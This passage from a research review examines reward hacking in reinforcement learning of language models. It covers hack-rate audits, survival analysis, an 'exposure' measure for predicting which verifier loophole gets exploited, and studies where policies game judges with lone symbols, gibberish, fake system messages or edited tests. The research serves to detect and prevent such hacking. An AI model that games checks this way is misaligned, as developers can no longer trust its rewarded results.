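The bound covers only the behaviour that the probing policy can produce. The same limit applies to *fuzzing*, which tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that any statistical guarantee from fuzzing covers only the flaws within that fuzzer's search space. If an Android app fails only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the fault. Similarly, an auditor who makes 300 attempts with a model that never opens the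 verifier's files learns nothing about loopholes in those files.

*STADS* (2018) suggests a way to estimate the remaining risk after a run that finds no exploit. It treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species, where each path through the program is a species. The chance that the next input reveals a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability, because the first input to expose a vulnerability would also take a new path. If the last new path appeared m inputs ago, a rough estimate of that upper limit is 1/m. An auditor could do the same with kinds of submission. If the model produced a new kind of wrong patch on attempt 299, then 300 attempts were too few, even if the verifier rejected them all. The difficulty is deciding which patches are of the same kind, which the software does automatically for program paths.

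### Survival curves

An audit of many tasks usually ends with exploits on some and censored results on others. A *survival curve* combines both to estimate the share of tasks still unexploited after each number of attempts. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, starts at 100%. At each attempt number where an exploit occurs, it multiplies the current share by the proportion of tasks still under test that were not exploited on that attempt.

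In a hypothetical audit of ten tasks, the auditor finds first exploits in four, at attempts 5, 20, 20 and 60. One task breaks down for technical reasons after 50 attempts, and the auditor finds no exploit in the other five within the limit of 100 attempts.

| Attempt | Tasks still under test | Event | Share unexploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 exploit | 0.90 |
| 20 | 9 | 2 exploits | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 |
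| 50 | 7 | 1 task drops out | 0.70 |
| 60 | 6 | 1 exploit | 0.70 × 5/6 = 0.58 |
| 100 | 5 | Testing stops | 0.58 |

The task that broke down counts as under test until attempt 50 and then leaves the calculation, so the auditor does not have to assume it was either exploited or safe.

Five of the ten tasks were still unexploited after 100 attempts, but the average over the four exploited tasks is 26 attempts, which makes the model seem to break a typical task quickly. A much weaker attacker that exploited only the first task, at attempt 5, would average 5 attempts and look about five times faster.

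The average time to first exploit, taken only over successes, can also barely depend on the hack rate. With a limit of 100 attempts per task, this average is 49 attempts at a hack rate of 0.2% and 50 at 0.02%, while the true mean waits are 500 and 5,000. When exploits are rare, the few that fall within the limit are spread almost evenly over it, so their average is about half the limit.

A better single number is the *restricted mean survival time*, the area under the survival curve up to the limit. In the example it is 70 attempts, the estimated average number a task survives with each task capped at 100. It is only meaningful when given with the limit.

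Some evaluations of language models already use these methods for other kinds of failure. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) treats a model's first wrong answer in a conversation as the event and censors conversations that reach eight turns without one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does the same for agents that may claim a payoff at any of 20 steps, and compares models using survival curves and restricted means. The method is valid only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close a task is to being exploited. If an auditor abandons tasks because the model seems to be getting nowhere, the remaining tasks will tend to be the easier ones to exploit, and the whole set will look easier to exploit than it is.

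### Timing the discovery of known bugs

Fuzzing research has the closest established practice. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put 118 real bugs from old bug reports back into current versions of seven widely used programs. A small check next to each bug records when an input *reaches* the faulty code and when it *triggers* the fault. They ran each of seven fuzzers on each program ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days, and estimated survival curves for each bug.

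The results depended heavily on the fuzzer. One bug in an image library involved a pointer to memory that the program had already released. The fuzzer honggfuzz took 57 seconds on average to trigger it, and another fuzzer took 23 minutes. The other five did not trigger it in any of their ten 24-hour trials, so the results list 24 hours for each of them as a minimum. The average across all seven fuzzers, 17.2 hours, is therefore not representative of any of them.

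The time limit also changed which fuzzer looked best. Over 24 hours, honggfuzz triggered bugs faster than the others. But in the seven-day trials, another fuzzer, MOPT-AFL, triggered 11 bugs after the first day that honggfuzz never triggered. Honggfuzz also ran at least three times as many inputs per second as the fuzzers based on an older program, AFL, so part of its early lead would disappear if speed were measured in inputs instead of hours.

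A fuzzer may reach a bug long before triggering it. Fuzzers reached one bug in an encryption library within 15 seconds but took about 20 hours on average to trigger it. An environment audit could similarly record when an attempt first opens the verifier's files or tampers with its inputs, and when such an attempt first earns a reward. A long gap would mean the model readily looks for exploits but can't yet complete one.

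Hazimeh and colleagues knew where the bugs were, an advantage that environment auditors lack. Even so, they had an input proving that the bug could be triggered for only 54 of the 118 bugs. The fuzzers triggered 43 of those 54 in 24 hours. When no fuzzer triggers one of the other 64, that bug may be hard or impossible to trigger. Auditors face the same doubt about almost every task that survives an ordinary audit.

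*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing verifiers with a fixed pool of prepared responses in place of a model. Random draws from the pool found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on a deliberately flawed mathematics verifier, and in 98 of 100 on a flawed verifier for structured tool calls. Every trial on the flawed verifiers found one within four queries. Strict verifiers for the same tasks never accepted an exploit at any budget. The exploits turned up quickly because the pool was full of them. If the draws were independent, about three in four from the mathematics pool must have been exploits, a rate no ordinary policy would approach before training. The test needs few queries to check for known weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how long a model would take to find an exploit.

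### Rates too small to sample

If a policy exploits an environment once in a million attempts, finding the exploit by direct sampling is impractical for most auditors. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a few samples can miss, though for harmful requests rather than reward hacking. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

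*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. The researcher draws responses from a second distribution, the *proposal*, in which the event is common, and corrects for this by giving each response a weight of P/Q, where P is its probability under the real model and Q is its probability under the proposal. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model and 1 in 10 under the proposal. Among 100 samples from the proposal, about ten will be that exploit, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Dividing their total weight by 100 gives about 1 in 10,000, the exploit's probability under the model.

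Angell and colleagues built their proposal distribution by shifting the model's internal activations towards compliance with harmful requests. Their estimates matched the rates measured from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward hacking, with much less accurate results. It trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on example solutions that exploited flawed verifiers in coding problems, and saved copies of the model during training. Each saved copy is a fixed policy with a hack rate that researchers can estimate. The test problems allowed kinds of exploit absent from the training examples, and each included a hint about its loophole. To build the proposal distribution, EleutherAI trained another copy of the model to write exploits without reasoning first. When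 that copy did reason, its reasoning tended towards exploits. EleutherAI gave the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, let it continue, and weighted each resulting exploit by how likely the model was to begin that way itself.

The table compares the estimates with rates from direct sampling, which used 64 attempts per problem for the first four rows and three for the last two.

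| Saved copy | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

In the earliest copies, the estimates were between several hundred and 100,000 times too low. The measured rate for copy 1 is rough because EleutherAI saw only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but no plausible error in it could explain a gap that large. The later estimates are closer but noisy, and two of them exceed 100%.

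The shortfall arises because early exploits were mostly accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in code the flawed verifier accepted. In copy 15, 62.5% of the reasoning that led to an exploit contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% in copy 44. The proposal produced deliberate exploits, so it seldom sampled this accidental reasoning. Four kinds of exploit that first appeared in copy 25 fit this explanation. They were generally more complicated than the others, and the estimate for them in that copy was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. The rate of harmful answers, which Angell and colleagues studied, may be easier to estimate because the shifted model reaches them in much the same way as the original.

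The speed at which EleutherAI's estimates rose over the first two or three copies still predicted which kinds of exploit would later pass a hack rate of 10%. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking, the predictions scored 0.90 with two copies and 1.00 with three. Estimates that used reasoning written by Claude scored 0.27 and 0.52. But the test had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had not been trained on exploits. EleutherAI did not test the method in a real reinforcement learning run, and it calls the task too easy to settle how well the method would work in one. The method could serve as an early warning, but a very low estimate is no evidence that an environment is safe.

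*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate proposal. It samples only from the original model and regularly shifts the sampling budget towards partly written responses whose internal representations suggest that the rare event is coming. Because every response comes from the model itself, the method could in principle catch accidental exploits, but only if the representations gave some sign of them in advance. The experiments covered safety-related tasks.

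### When tasks differ and attempts learn

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ holds for one task with one hack rate. If p is the average hack rate of a set of tasks, the formula overstates how many of them an audit will exploit. In the invented set below, half the tasks have a hack rate of 10% and half have 0.01%, so the average is about 5%.

| Attempts per task | Tasks exploited if every task had the average rate | Tasks exploited in the mixed set |
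|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

An auditor who stopped at 1,000 attempts might conclude that about 45% of the tasks were clean.

Real sets of tasks have a wider range of rates than this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of these chances over the set fell much more slowly, because a small share of problems had extremely low success rates and made up most of the average once the chances for the others had fallen. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which produced a harmful answer to every harmful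 prompt within the budget and so had no group of prompts with extremely low success rates.

These low rates cannot be measured task by task, because with 100 attempts, a task with a rate of 0.5% and one with a rate of 0.001% will often both show zero successes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution of rates in which the share of tasks below one success per budget matches the share that had no successes. They then calculate how the average would grow with more attempts. On synthetic data, this predicted the growth rate with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages. For hackability audits, the distribution would also need to include a share of tasks with a rate of exactly zero, because some verifiers may have no loophole the model can use.

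Attempts are not independent when the model can learn from earlier ones. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the checklist task again, but showed each model its reward after a failed attempt and asked it to reflect on how to do better before trying again. GPT-4o-mini had never edited the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts, which puts its hack rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence. With reflection, it did so in 2% of its 512 sequences of attempts. Even at 0.03% per attempt, a sequence of independent attempts would have to be about 67 long to reach 2%, and sequences in a companion test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lasted five or ten. Reflection raised the hack rate more for the more capable models, to as high as 97%. The setting favours exploits because honest work could never earn a high reward, but the result shows that a bound from 10,000 independent attempts is a poor guide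 to the hack rate over ten linked ones.

When attempts share a memory, the unit of measurement also changes from a single attempt to a sequence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* defines a model's hack rate over a sequence of games, and counts the sequence as hacked if the model cheats in any of them. Its leaderboard uses sequences of three games and its difficulty tests use single games, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. They can't be safely converted by assuming that games are independent, because a model that has hacked once almost always hacks again. Under that assumption, a rate of 30% over three games would mean 11% per game.

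Survival analysis can detect both problems through the *hazard*, the chance that the next attempt is an exploit given that none has been so far. For independent attempts at one task, the hazard stays at p. It rises if the model learns from its failures. Across a mixed set of tasks it falls, because the easily exploited tasks drop out first, leaving the resistant ones. An auditor can therefore plot the hazard to check whether 1/p is a meaningful estimate of the mean wait before reporting it.

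In training the policy itself changes, and Deng and colleagues find that its initial hack rate alone does not determine when exploitation becomes dominant.

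## Which loophole a model finds first

A loophole can change a policy directly only if the policy tries it and the verifier rewards the attempt. *Exposure* combines these two conditions in one number, the expected count of rewarded exploits that a loophole produces in each training step:

exposure = attempts per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Suppose a policy makes 256 attempts per step, 3% of them use a certain loophole, and the verifier accepts 60% of those. The policy then tries the loophole about 7.7 times per step and is rewarded for it about 4.6 times. Suppose the verifier also has a second loophole that works 95% of the time, but the policy tries it in only 0.3% of attempts. The policy is rewarded for that one about 0.7 times per step. An auditor who examined only the verifier would fix the second loophole first, although the policy is rewarded for the first more than six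 times as often.

Because propensity depends on the policy, one environment can have quite different exposures with two different starting models.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Testing a verifier only on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker scored each answer, and a language-model judge reviewed the answers that the checker rejected. They tried a small DeepSeek model as the judge, then a copy fine-tuned to judge better. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

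After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge surged, but the policy's real accuracy did not. The policy had begun to submit lone symbols and long stretches of gibberish. It never exploited the original judge, although in a separate test that judge had accepted 23.6% of lone-symbol answers and the fine-tuned copy had accepted 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws.

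Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure could explain such cases. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. Each step had 256 attempts, eight at each of 32 problems, and one of seven language-model judges supplied the only reward. They tracked 14 families of loophole, 13 of them from the earlier study. The families include lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages.

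They measured both factors before training. For the false-positive rate, they submitted a fixed example of each family to each judge on 471 problems. For the propensity, they drew 4,000 responses from the starting policy on each of two problem sets, one hard and one easy.

Only 19 of the untouched policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families of behaviour, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given a total exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the behaviours by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the loopholes. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the doses so that every family had each dose once. This let them test the same judge, with its false-positive rates fixed, on policies with different propensities.

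The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs that combined four judges, both problem sets and the three starting policies
- nine runs with the other three judges, on hard problems only
- three control runs without seeded examples, on hard problems.

Lyu and colleagues ran a gold check on 200 outputs every ten steps. They counted a loophole as taking hold when its share of exploits was at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive checks, and they dated the onset to the first of the two.

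### The highest exposure won

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first loophole to take hold was the one with the highest starting exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That loophole had the highest false-positive rate in six runs, the highest propensity in two, and neither in five.

Predicting whether a loophole takes hold at all is easier, and exposure has a smaller advantage over the other predictors. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, exposure scored 0.974 on the 24 runs with the first four judges, the false-positive rate 0.937 and propensity 0.847. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, worse than guessing.

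No loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. This threshold, derived from the first four judges, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges.

Two of the judges were the DeepSeek model and its fine-tuned copy. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and just the opening words of an explanation on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, all three starting policies exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original. That policy was also the only one whose highest exposure to the original judge exceeded 1.92.

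In these runs the seeded examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is a large share. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more with only two seeded loopholes each, whose examples together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that one loophole had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate, and recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the loophole with the higher exposure took hold first. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs.

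| Judge | Loophole | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of expert authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Unsupported "proof" of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone symbol | 2.58% | 69% | 4.55 | 40 |
| | Opening words of an explanation | 0.56% | 86% | 1.24 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported "proof" of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
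| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

In the first two pairs, the false-positive rate alone picks the wrong loophole. In the third, propensity alone does.

### Onset and the number of rewards

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. Over the 12 first onsets in the main runs, the onset step fell approximately as one over exposure, so a loophole with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time. The fitted curve is close to

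onset step ≈ 280 / exposure.

The loophole in the opening example, with an exposure of 4.6, would take hold at about step 60. The fit is loose, so the 90% range runs from about step 30 to step 110.

A simple explanation of the pattern is that a loophole takes hold after the policy has collected a certain number of rewards from it, between 234 and 804 in the main runs. The rate of these rewards rises before onset because GRPO is already reinforcing the behaviour. In the six runs with two seeded loopholes, the rate rose faster than in the main runs, and exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, though still within the recorded range.

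### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Exposure doesn't explain why exploitation became common only on hard problems. Some loopholes on the easy set had exposures as high as 9.4, twice that of the opening example, but stayed rare. Stricter judging doesn't explain it either, since the judges accepted 14.7% of loophole responses on both sets.

Part of the reason is the larger advantage that GRPO gives an accepted exploit on a hard problem. The judge also rejects some exploits, and a rejected exploit has a negative advantage, which is larger when the rest of the group succeeds. If *f* is the loophole's false-positive rate and *q* is the share of all responses that the judge accepts, the average advantage of trying the loophole is approximately

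(*f* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

The table works this out for a false-positive rate of 60%, with acceptance rates typical of the two problem sets early in training.

| | Hard problems (*q* = 21%) | Easy problems (*q* = 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of an accepted exploit | +1.94 | +0.73 |
| Advantage of a rejected exploit | −0.52 | −1.36 |
| Average over all tries | +0.96 | −0.10 |

On the easy problems, the loophole earns 4.6 rewards per step, but GRPO still makes it slightly less common because ordinary attempts succeed more often. This result does not depend on dividing by the standard deviation, since Dr. GRPO omits that step and the sign of *f* − *q* stays the same.

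Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity to get a second score. It ranked the winner first in the same 18 runs as exposure did. It was slightly better than exposure at predicting whether a loophole would take hold (0.993 against 0.974), and most of the gain came from the easy problems.

An earlier experiment by Egashira and colleagues fits the same account. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the damage in simple arithmetic tasks was tied to the advantage of a wrongly rewarded behaviour multiplied by how often the policy produced it at the start. The policy reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound verifier, but only 0.6% with one that rewarded wrong answers containing a particular word. It did not exploit a flaw that gave a reward only half the time, because honest answers succeeded more often.

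Easy tasks do not always prevent reward hacking, however. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under a list of visible rules and also earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the visible score required following every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, the word appeared in half of the outputs by step 38. This took 47 steps with only the easiest rule, which the model already followed every time, and 77 steps with seven rules that it could gradually learn. The bonus was added to the honest score, so when every attempt scored the same on the visible task, the hidden word was the only difference between them. By contrast, with a verifier that gives 0 or 1, an exploit can never earn more than an honest solution, so the policy gains nothing by hacking a task it always solves.

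### Blocking one loophole

Developers who find a loophole usually try to close it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four repeats of earlier runs on hard problems. Each used the same judge and starting policy as before, but added a rule that rejected all responses from one family.

In two of these runs, the rule blocked the loophole where the judge had the highest false-positive rate, but the policy still exploited the same loophole as in the original run. In the other two, the rule blocked the loophole that the policy had originally exploited. The policy switched to a different one, and exploitation started only 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

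Before training, Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict which loophole would win in each of the four runs, and they were right in three. In the fourth, they predicted the fake system message, but a claim of expert authority won. The judge accepted the fake message 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all responses, so the average advantage of trying it was only about 0.1. The claim of expert authority ranked third by exposure, but the judge accepted it about twice as often as the fake message. The advantage-based score was also wrong in this run, because it favoured a loophole other than these two.

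The false-positive rate alone did not predict which loophole would be found first in any of the four cases. The repairs also helped little by themselves, because a delay of 10 or 20 steps is small in a run of 300. When several loopholes have similar exposures, a developer has to close all of them or lower the policy's propensity to use them.

### Later takeovers

In six of the 46 runs, a second loophole later replaced the one that took hold first, and in all six the judge accepted the replacement more often. Starting exposure does not predict these replacements. In three of the runs with two seeded loopholes, the replacement had a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46, below the level at which any loophole took hold in the main runs.

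The formula for the average advantage explains why. In the run with the Qwen2.5-7B judge in the table of seeded pairs, the judge accepted about 22% of the starting policy's responses. It accepted the lone symbol 69% of the time, which gave the symbol an average advantage of about 1.1, and the opening words 86% of the time, which gave them about 1.5. GRPO favoured both, but the policy produced the lone symbol almost five times as often, so the symbol collected more rewards and took hold by step 40. Once lone symbols made up most of a group, the judge accepted about 69% of the group, so the symbol's average advantage fell to about zero, while the opening words still had one of about 0.4. The opening words took hold at step 170 and had replaced the lone symbol by the end of the run.

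A better loophole can replace the first one only if the policy keeps trying it. In one run with the claim of authority and the unsupported "proof", the judge accepted the "proof" more often, but the policy had stopped producing it by the time it would have had the advantage. The policy kept using the claim of authority instead. When a switch does happen, a developer who monitors only the first exploit could miss it and might mistake that exploit's decline for a recovery.

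### How fine-tuning data gives a policy its first exploits

Lyu and colleagues planted their loopholes deliberately, but ordinary training data can introduce loopholes by accident. *Countdown-Code* describes an arithmetic game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one containing the problem and its solution, the other containing the test. It can solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the test or the target. A gold check compares the solution with the original problem.

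The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to write about 16,000 example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats, though o4-mini had not been told to cheat. The data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, which Rajan audited, went through the same kind of filter.

The researchers first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered examples and trained them with GRPO again. Their hack rates were close to zero after fine-tuning, but two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached 80% to 90% during GRPO. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout the same GRPO training.

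The proportion of cheating examples appears to matter more than their number. In a second test, three 3-billion-parameter models each learned from 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Hacking generally started later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% with every share, even though the 5% set contained only 100 cheats. It had stayed below 20% with the larger set, which contained 190 cheats.

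The examples may also determine which loophole a policy uses. Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from o4-mini's examples, cheated almost entirely by changing the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through GRPO alone, always changed the target. The verifier accepts both kinds of cheating, so a difference in false-positive rates cannot explain why the models used different ones. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

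A small share of cheating examples is not enough to make every model hack. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same filtered data as Qwen2.5-7B but hardly hacked. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama produced fewer exploits after fine-tuning or was less affected by the rewards for them. EleutherAI found a similar difference between model families when it fine-tuned models on hacking examples.

### How far the prediction carries

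Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model, trained for 300 steps on one kind of mathematics problem. The 12 runs in which exploitation took hold start from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The six runs with two seeded loopholes are more independent because each has its own starting policy.

The biggest gap in the experiments is that exploitation never took hold without seeding. The three control runs showed none, and a fourth unseeded run, against the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge, produced only five loophole responses in 76,800 attempts. If the fitted curve held for exposures as low as 0.03, onset would come after about 10,000 steps, but the experiments don't support extending it that far. For this model and these judges, a developer who measured natural exposures would have correctly predicted no exploitation in 300 steps.

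Other policies find such loopholes unaided. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained discovered lone symbols and gibberish. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs on a set of mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so in such a case exposure at the start can at best indicate how likely exploitation is.

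In another experiment, Prime Intellect measured how a model's natural propensity for a behavior affects how quickly it learns to hack. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward whenever it used a certain word. The rewarded word was different in each run, so the runs differed mainly in how often the model had used that word before training.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
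|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

The words took hold in order of exposure, and the rarest was at 47.7% and still rising when training stopped. But the time each word took was not inversely proportional to its exposure. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only 1.6 times as long. The lowest shares are rough, since they correspond to counts of one, two and three in 640 stories. The learning rate was also 100 times higher than in the other study, and the two studies measured onset differently. The ranking of loopholes by exposure may therefore apply more widely than the formula for when they take hold.

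Sampling also cannot measure very small propensities. If a loophole never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is below about 0.075% at 95% confidence, and with 256 attempts per step its exposure is at most 0.19. That is a tenth of the level at which exploitation took hold in 300 steps, but it could still do so in a much longer run. Exposure also ranks only the loopholes the auditor has already listed, and a larger policy may find one that is not on the list.

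Finally, exposure doesn't account for Deng and colleagues' finding that some rewarded exploits are more useful to the policy than others. In one of their coding environments, a program could earn full reward by passing a few tests shown in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those tests, ordinary wrong solutions were much more common than programs with the expected answers written in. Based on exposure, the ordinary mistakes should have spread first, but writing in the answers came to dominate training. They also found that rewarding an exploit on one problem can make hacking more likely on others, and that this effect is much stronger for some problems. A trick that works on any problem with visible tests can spread this way, while a mistake specific to one problem is of little use on others.

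## Training length and the onset of hacking

Training changes the model at every step, unlike an audit, which leaves it unchanged however many attempts it includes. Each exploit that the verifier rewards makes the next one more likely, so a loophole that a policy uses once in 200 attempts at the start of a run can appear in most of its attempts later on.

A simple model shows how this compounds. Suppose that a policy starts with a hack rate of 0.5% and makes 256 attempts per step, and that each rewarded exploit raises the odds of another by 0.5%. If the policy were fixed, it would produce about 1.3 exploits per step for as long as anyone kept sampling. With training, its hack rate would rise as follows:

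| Training step | 0 | 79 | 118 | 142 | 159 | 162 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The hack rate takes 79 steps to double the first time and 39 the second, because a higher hack rate produces more exploits for the next update to reinforce. An auditor who doubles the number of attempts from 79 steps' worth to 158 finds twice as many exploits, whereas the hack rate rises from 1% to nearly 40% over a 158-step training run.

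In this model the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the starting hack rate, as Lyu and colleagues found for exposure. The model leaves out chance, competition from honest solutions, and GRPO no longer reinforcing exploits once every attempt in a group is an exploit. In Prime Intellect's story-writing experiments, the wait depended less on the starting rate when that rate was above about 1%. Each doubling of a word's starting frequency then saved only three to five steps, as would happen if the frequency grew by a fixed factor per step.

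### Overoptimisation of learned rewards

Researchers studied the effect of training length before verifiers with loopholes became the main concern. In 2022 developers commonly trained language models against a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises such a score too hard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human judgements, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

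They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling takes n responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so n is an attempt budget. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it uses an optimisation budget. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score R as a function of d, the distance between the starting policy and the optimised one. (Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The formulas that fitted best were

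R = d(α − β d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a proxy with a smaller β can be optimised further before the gains start to shrink. Without a penalty on distance, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. d is therefore roughly proportional to training length, and the second formula can be read as a curve over a training run. Gao and colleagues tested the first formula by fitting it to samples of up to 1,000 responses and then checking it with up to 60,000.

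Two results in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" complicate comparisons between budgets and between models. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so the same distance does not mean the same amount of optimisation. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. For policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. However, both policies came from the same family and were prepared in the same way, so this comparison leaves out most of the differences between models that affect hack rates elsewhere.

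*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended earlier work on overoptimization to methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. The formula used for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Hacking tends to rise more abruptly when a verifier has a loophole than when a learned reward model has errors. A learned reward model is slightly wrong about many responses, so the gold score falls gradually as the policy shifts towards responses the reward model overrates. A verifier with a loophole can score nearly every response correctly until the policy starts to use the loophole, and then the hack rate may climb from a few percent to more than half within a few dozen steps. Studies of such verifiers therefore usually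 report an *onset*, the step at which the hack rate passes a threshold.

### Three definitions of onset

The threshold differs between studies. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Lyu and colleagues use a much smaller rise that lasts for two checks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine two signals. They train a policy against a language-model judge that scores open-ended answers, and plant a loophole by adding 0.5 to the score whenever an answer has a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They also record the judge's score without the bonus, so they can measure the gap between the two rewards at every step.

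They define onset as the first step at which the average gap and the feature's share of top-scoring answers, both smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. They try three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 onset steps. They report the most common of these, or the earliest if there is a tie, along with the full range.

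An invented run shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose that its hack rate rises smoothly:

| Training step | 0 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate (%) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 37.8 | 50.0 |

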